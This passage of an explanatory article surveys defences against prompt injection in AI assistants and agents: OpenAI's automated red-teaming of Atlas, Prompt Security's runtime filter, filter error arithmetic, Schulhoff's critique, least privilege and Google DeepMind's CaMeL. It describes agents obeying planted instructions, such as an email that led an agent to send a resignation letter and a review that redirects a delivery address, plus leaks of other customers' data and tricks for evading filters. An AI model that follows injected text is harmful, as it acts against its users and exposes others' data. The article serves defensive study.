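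A better model is still worth having. If attackers behaved the same way, the improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the browser test would prevent almost nine in ten successful attacks. Attackers who need more attempts also spend more and are easier to notice. David C expects most attackers to need to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them early.

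OpenAI's post on Atlas describes one way to get such improvements. The company trained an LLM to attack its browser agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model can test an injection in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before settling on it. One attack it found was an email containing instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

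This method has an advantage over outside attackers because it uses the agent's private reasoning, which they can't see. OpenAI says the method also found strategies that its human testers had missed. But the training can only help against attacks OpenAI has found and ones similar enough for the lesson to carry over, and the post gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI doesn't rely on the model alone. It also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need for the task, and to check carefully when it asks permission to send an email or buy something.

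## Filtering at runtime and adding other defences

Because a model sometimes follows injected instructions, Golan's approach is to put other software between the model and its users. He described his product to Okta as "a sort of firewall for GenAI". It reads the text going to and from the model and acts on what it finds.

### One message through the filter

Suppose the furniture shop installs this filter, and a customer asks its assistant for the last ten complaints about late sofas. The filter must first receive the message, which Golan told Pulse 2.0 it can do through an SDK, an API or a reverse proxy. An SDK is ready-made code that the shop's programmers add to the assistant. With an API, they write the connection themselves, sending each message to Prompt Security and waiting for a verdict. A reverse proxy is a server that relays traffic between the assistant and the model. Prompt Security's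 *Prompt for Homegrown Apps* shows a programmer switching to the proxy by changing one line of code, which sets the address where the application sends its requests.

The filter then inspects the message. F5's *Securing the LLM User Experience with an AI Firewall* (2024) describes how this worked when F5 and Prompt Security combined their products. The filter looks for known attack templates, such as the DAN prompts, and uses machine-learning models to recognise attacks in unfamiliar wording. Other checks look for personal data, passwords, source code and forbidden topics. In F5's demonstrations, the filter blocked one prompt because it contained a New York street address and was set to reject another, about a Canadian election, as "News & Politics". Machine learning makes the filter harder to evade than a list of banned phrases, but the filter can still misclassify messages.

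The shop's policy determines what happens next. Golan told Okta that customers choose whether the product logs, alters or blocks a message that breaks their rules, and that the rules can differ between, say, the chief executive and the marketing team. LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to many different models, and its guide to Prompt Security's filter gives examples. The filter can replace a social security number in a prompt with "[REDACTED]" and send the rest to the model. If it detects an injection, it can return an error that lists the violations. If the shop displays this error unchanged, the attacker learns which check to evade.

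If the message gets through, the filter can still check the reply for other people's details. According to F5, it can also block a reply that is too similar to the system prompt. The filter raises an alert if the reply contains a "canary", a word that the model should never produce.

How much of this happens depends on the settings. In LiteLLM's version, a check on the customer's message doesn't cover the reply, so the shop has to add a second check. If the assistant displays its reply while the model is still writing, the default reply check examines the text every five chunks. It can stop the rest of the reply, but not take back what the customer has already read. A stricter setting holds the whole reply until the check ends, which makes the customer wait. If a check on an uploaded file takes longer than 30 seconds, the default is to pass the original file to the model. These defaults keep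 the assistant fast and available, but a few of the ten complainants' names could reach the customer before the filter reacts.

A filter that checks only what customers type would miss the planted review, because the assistant fetches it from the shop's own website. SentinelOne's *Turn Blind Trust into Verified Control with Prompt Security for Agentic AI* describes extending inspection to agents' tool calls, starting with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking agents to outside services.

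### The layers around the filter

Golan also sells ways to find AI tools that employees use without approval. A browser plug-in or a program on each laptop gives the security team a list of these tools and a record of who sent which prompt to which service and when. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that his company saw 50 new AI apps a day and had catalogued more than 12,000, about 40 percent of which trained by default on whatever users entered. A company needs to know about a service before it can inspect traffic to it, although finding the service doesn't itself stop an injection.

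For approved tools, the product can remove sensitive data from a prompt before it leaves the company. F5 says the product can recognise more than 200 kinds of passwords, access keys and similar secrets. This mainly protects against careless employees, but it also limits what a successful injection can steal from the outside service.

Prompt Security offers red teaming and a tool called Prompt Fuzzer for use before release. The tool helps developers test and strengthen a system prompt. In his profile on Qwoted, a site that connects journalists with experts, Golan mentions a test in which a finance assistant exposed personal data.

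Golan argues for runtime protection by pointing to the limits of such testing. The company in his support-agent story already ran regular red-team exercises and still had a leak. Testers can try only a sample of possible conversations, whereas a filter can check every message customers send, which is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. But the story doesn't show that a filter would have caught the leak, and Golan doesn't say whether his company ran those messages through its own filter.

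Prompt Security added authorisation by user role in March 2025. In SiliconANGLE's *Prompt Security launches authorization features to strengthen AI data access controls* (2025), Golan worries that employees can ask an AI tool for colleagues' salaries or performance reviews. The feature identifies the user through the company's login system, checks the request, and blocks the answer or masks part of it according to rules for each department. This is the closest of his layers to least privilege, but it acts later than an ordinary permission system. A database can refuse to release the salary file without interpreting the question, whereas Prompt Security's feature inspects prompts and replies, so even after identifying the user it has to determine whether the text reveals a salary.

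Since the acquisition, SentinelOne has presented Prompt Security's inspection as one of three controls for AI agents. The others are SentinelOne's established software for detecting attacks on computers and Prompt Security's open-source tools for hardening the agents. SentinelOne's *ClawSec* describes these tools as modules that work together, not as "a single defense mechanism".

### What a 99 percent filter does with a million prompts

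In the Pulse 2.0 interview, Golan claimed a "minimal false positive rate" for his product but gave no figure. Even a very low rate can matter a lot. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts. If it reads a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, it will catch 99 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless prompts.

The filter catches 99 attacks and misses one. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts is a real attack, because harmless prompts are so much more common. If the shop blocks everything the filter flags, it also blocks those 10,000 harmless prompts. If it only logs the flagged prompts and an employee spends two minutes on each, checking them takes about 337 hours. The shop can make the filter less sensitive, but the filter will then miss more attacks.

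Missing one attack in 100 matters more when one attacker can keep trying than when 100 people try once each. If one attacker makes 100 independent tries, each with a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99 percent detection "a failing grade" in application security, since an attacker's job is to find the other 1 percent.

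A second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. If each filter misses 1 percent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one attack in 10,000. But if the developers trained both on similar English examples, an attack in another language may fool both. Suppose the second filter misses half of the attacks that get past the first. Together they miss one in 200, half as many as one filter alone. If either filter can block a message and their false alarms are unrelated, the shop also turns away nearly twice as many harmless customers.

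Layered defence works better when the layers fail for different reasons. A permission check on the shop's database doesn't process the customer's message, so wording that gets past a filter has no effect on it.

### Schulhoff's objection

Sander Schulhoff, a guest on Golan's podcast in September 2024, thinks companies shouldn't buy these filters. He ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. In December 2025 he said that "guardrails do not work" in the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*.

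He gives his reasons more fully in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. The number of possible prompts to a model such as GPT-5 has a million zeros, so a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks still lets through a practically endless supply. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a random sample of attacks could measure a filter just as well as a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people can estimate the views of a large country.

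Attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Schulhoff says sellers usually test a filter on a fixed set of prompts that were written to fool other models, not the filter. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the filter will stop someone who studies it and changes tactics. Research, including some of Schulhoff's own, has found that many published defences fail against attackers who adapt. People in the industry also told him that some products rely heavily on their performance in English, although translating an attack is a well-known trick.

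Schulhoff also denies that filters deter attackers. In his competitions, people kept trying until they got through, even if it took a bit longer. He worries that a company with a filter will become overconfident and neglect better protection. He sells courses and red-teaming services, so he too has a commercial interest in how companies spend their security budgets, though he advises most of them to buy less.

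The best reply is that most people who misuse a chatbot aren't competing to break it. A hacking contestant expects a filter and has set aside time to beat it, but a bored customer who gets an error message may well give up. The curious user in Golan's story was somewhere in between. Manning, a technology publisher, similarly says that filters block many obvious attacks but aren't hard boundaries, so companies should combine them with monitoring and containment.

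Filters also leave a record that a company can act on. If the furniture shop suspends an account after ten blocked messages, the attacker in the invented example has about a 10 percent chance of success instead of 63 percent. The attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and may attract attention. Suspending accounts helps much less against planted reviews. An attacker can test a review elsewhere and post only the version that works, so the shop may see no failed attempts.

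Schulhoff agrees that companies should log everything their AI systems receive and produce, but on the podcast he recommended this mainly to improve the product and saw little security value in it. He also praised a company whose software finds AI systems that its customers didn't know they were running, and Golan sells much the same thing. So they disagree mostly about Golan's injection filter, not his whole platform.

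### Limiting what the agent can reach

Schulhoff's advice, which supports the principle of least privilege, is to assume that users can make an AI system reveal any data it can reach and take any action it can take. He thinks a chatbot's owner has little to fear from prompt injection if the chatbot can see only the current user's data and affect only that user.

*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives guidance on applying it from Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud company AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. When an agent looks something up, the system should limit the query to what the user has permission to see, before any result reaches the model. If a person can't open a record in the ordinary application, the agent acting for them shouldn't be able to open it either. "The model is never the control," they write.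 They also recommend default-deny access, where the system refuses any request that no rule expressly allows.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues against relying on filters, saying "you can't filter away broken authorization". It recommends giving access only to named identities, not to anonymous visitors.

To set these limits, someone has to decide which records and actions each task needs, then update the rules as the business changes. If employees already have access to far too much, an agent that copies their permissions will too. Tight limits also make an agent less useful. A support agent that can't read other customers' tickets can't detect that 30 people have reported the same broken hinge, unless the shop gives it a separate list of known faults with the names removed.

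Permissions can also fail. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Fogel describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries meant to contain it. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent no more than two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta in a session without human approval. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the parts.

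He wants companies to add live monitoring, automatic ways to stop an agent, and login credentials that expire quickly. But monitoring takes time to set up. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the detection rules. Pogorelec notes that the riskiest agents are running during that time.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

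CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, limits how a fetched document can influence an agent. Willison explains that it builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can plan tool use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools.

This separation leaves a gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the email address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

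CaMeL closes this gap by having the privileged model write the plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Special software runs the program one step at a time and tracks where each piece of data came from. Because the address came from untrusted notes, the software checks a policy before sending the email. If the address isn't on a trusted list, it can refuse or ask the user for approval.

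At the furniture shop, the customer who asks whether a bed is hard to put together would trigger a plan to fetch the reviews, summarise them and display the summary. The plan has no step that changes a delivery address, and the planted review can't add one. The review might still make the quarantined model write a false summary, so the customer could get bad advice about the bed.

CaMeL's creators acknowledge that users must write and maintain security policies. Too many approval requests can also lead people to click "yes" without thinking. CaMeL is better suited to tasks that the system can plan in advance than to tasks where each step depends on what the agent reads. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose proposals also limit what agents can do, deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks in return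 for more security.

### What would have stopped the support-agent leak

An input filter might have stopped the leak in Golan's story, but the user's messages were in ordinary language, and nobody has published them. A filter on the replies would have had to tell one customer's details from another's, which is hard from the text alone because a legitimate reply may also contain a name, an address and an order number.

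Limiting the agent to the current customer's records would have kept other customers' tickets out of its replies, whatever the prompt contained. With this limit, the ticket system takes the customer's identity from their login, not from anything the model writes. The user can still get the model to request someone else's ticket, but the system won't return it. The company would also have needed to withhold its internal case summaries, including those about the current customer. CaMeL wouldn't have helped without a similar rule, because the attacker was the user, whose request the privileged model is supposed to follow.

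The same limit wouldn't stop the planted review, because the assistant has permission to change the address on the reader's own order. The shop could use a design like CaMeL, or make customers confirm a new address on a separate page that the assistant can't operate. If it does neither, a runtime filter may be the only defence against the assistant following the review and changing the delivery address for the bed.
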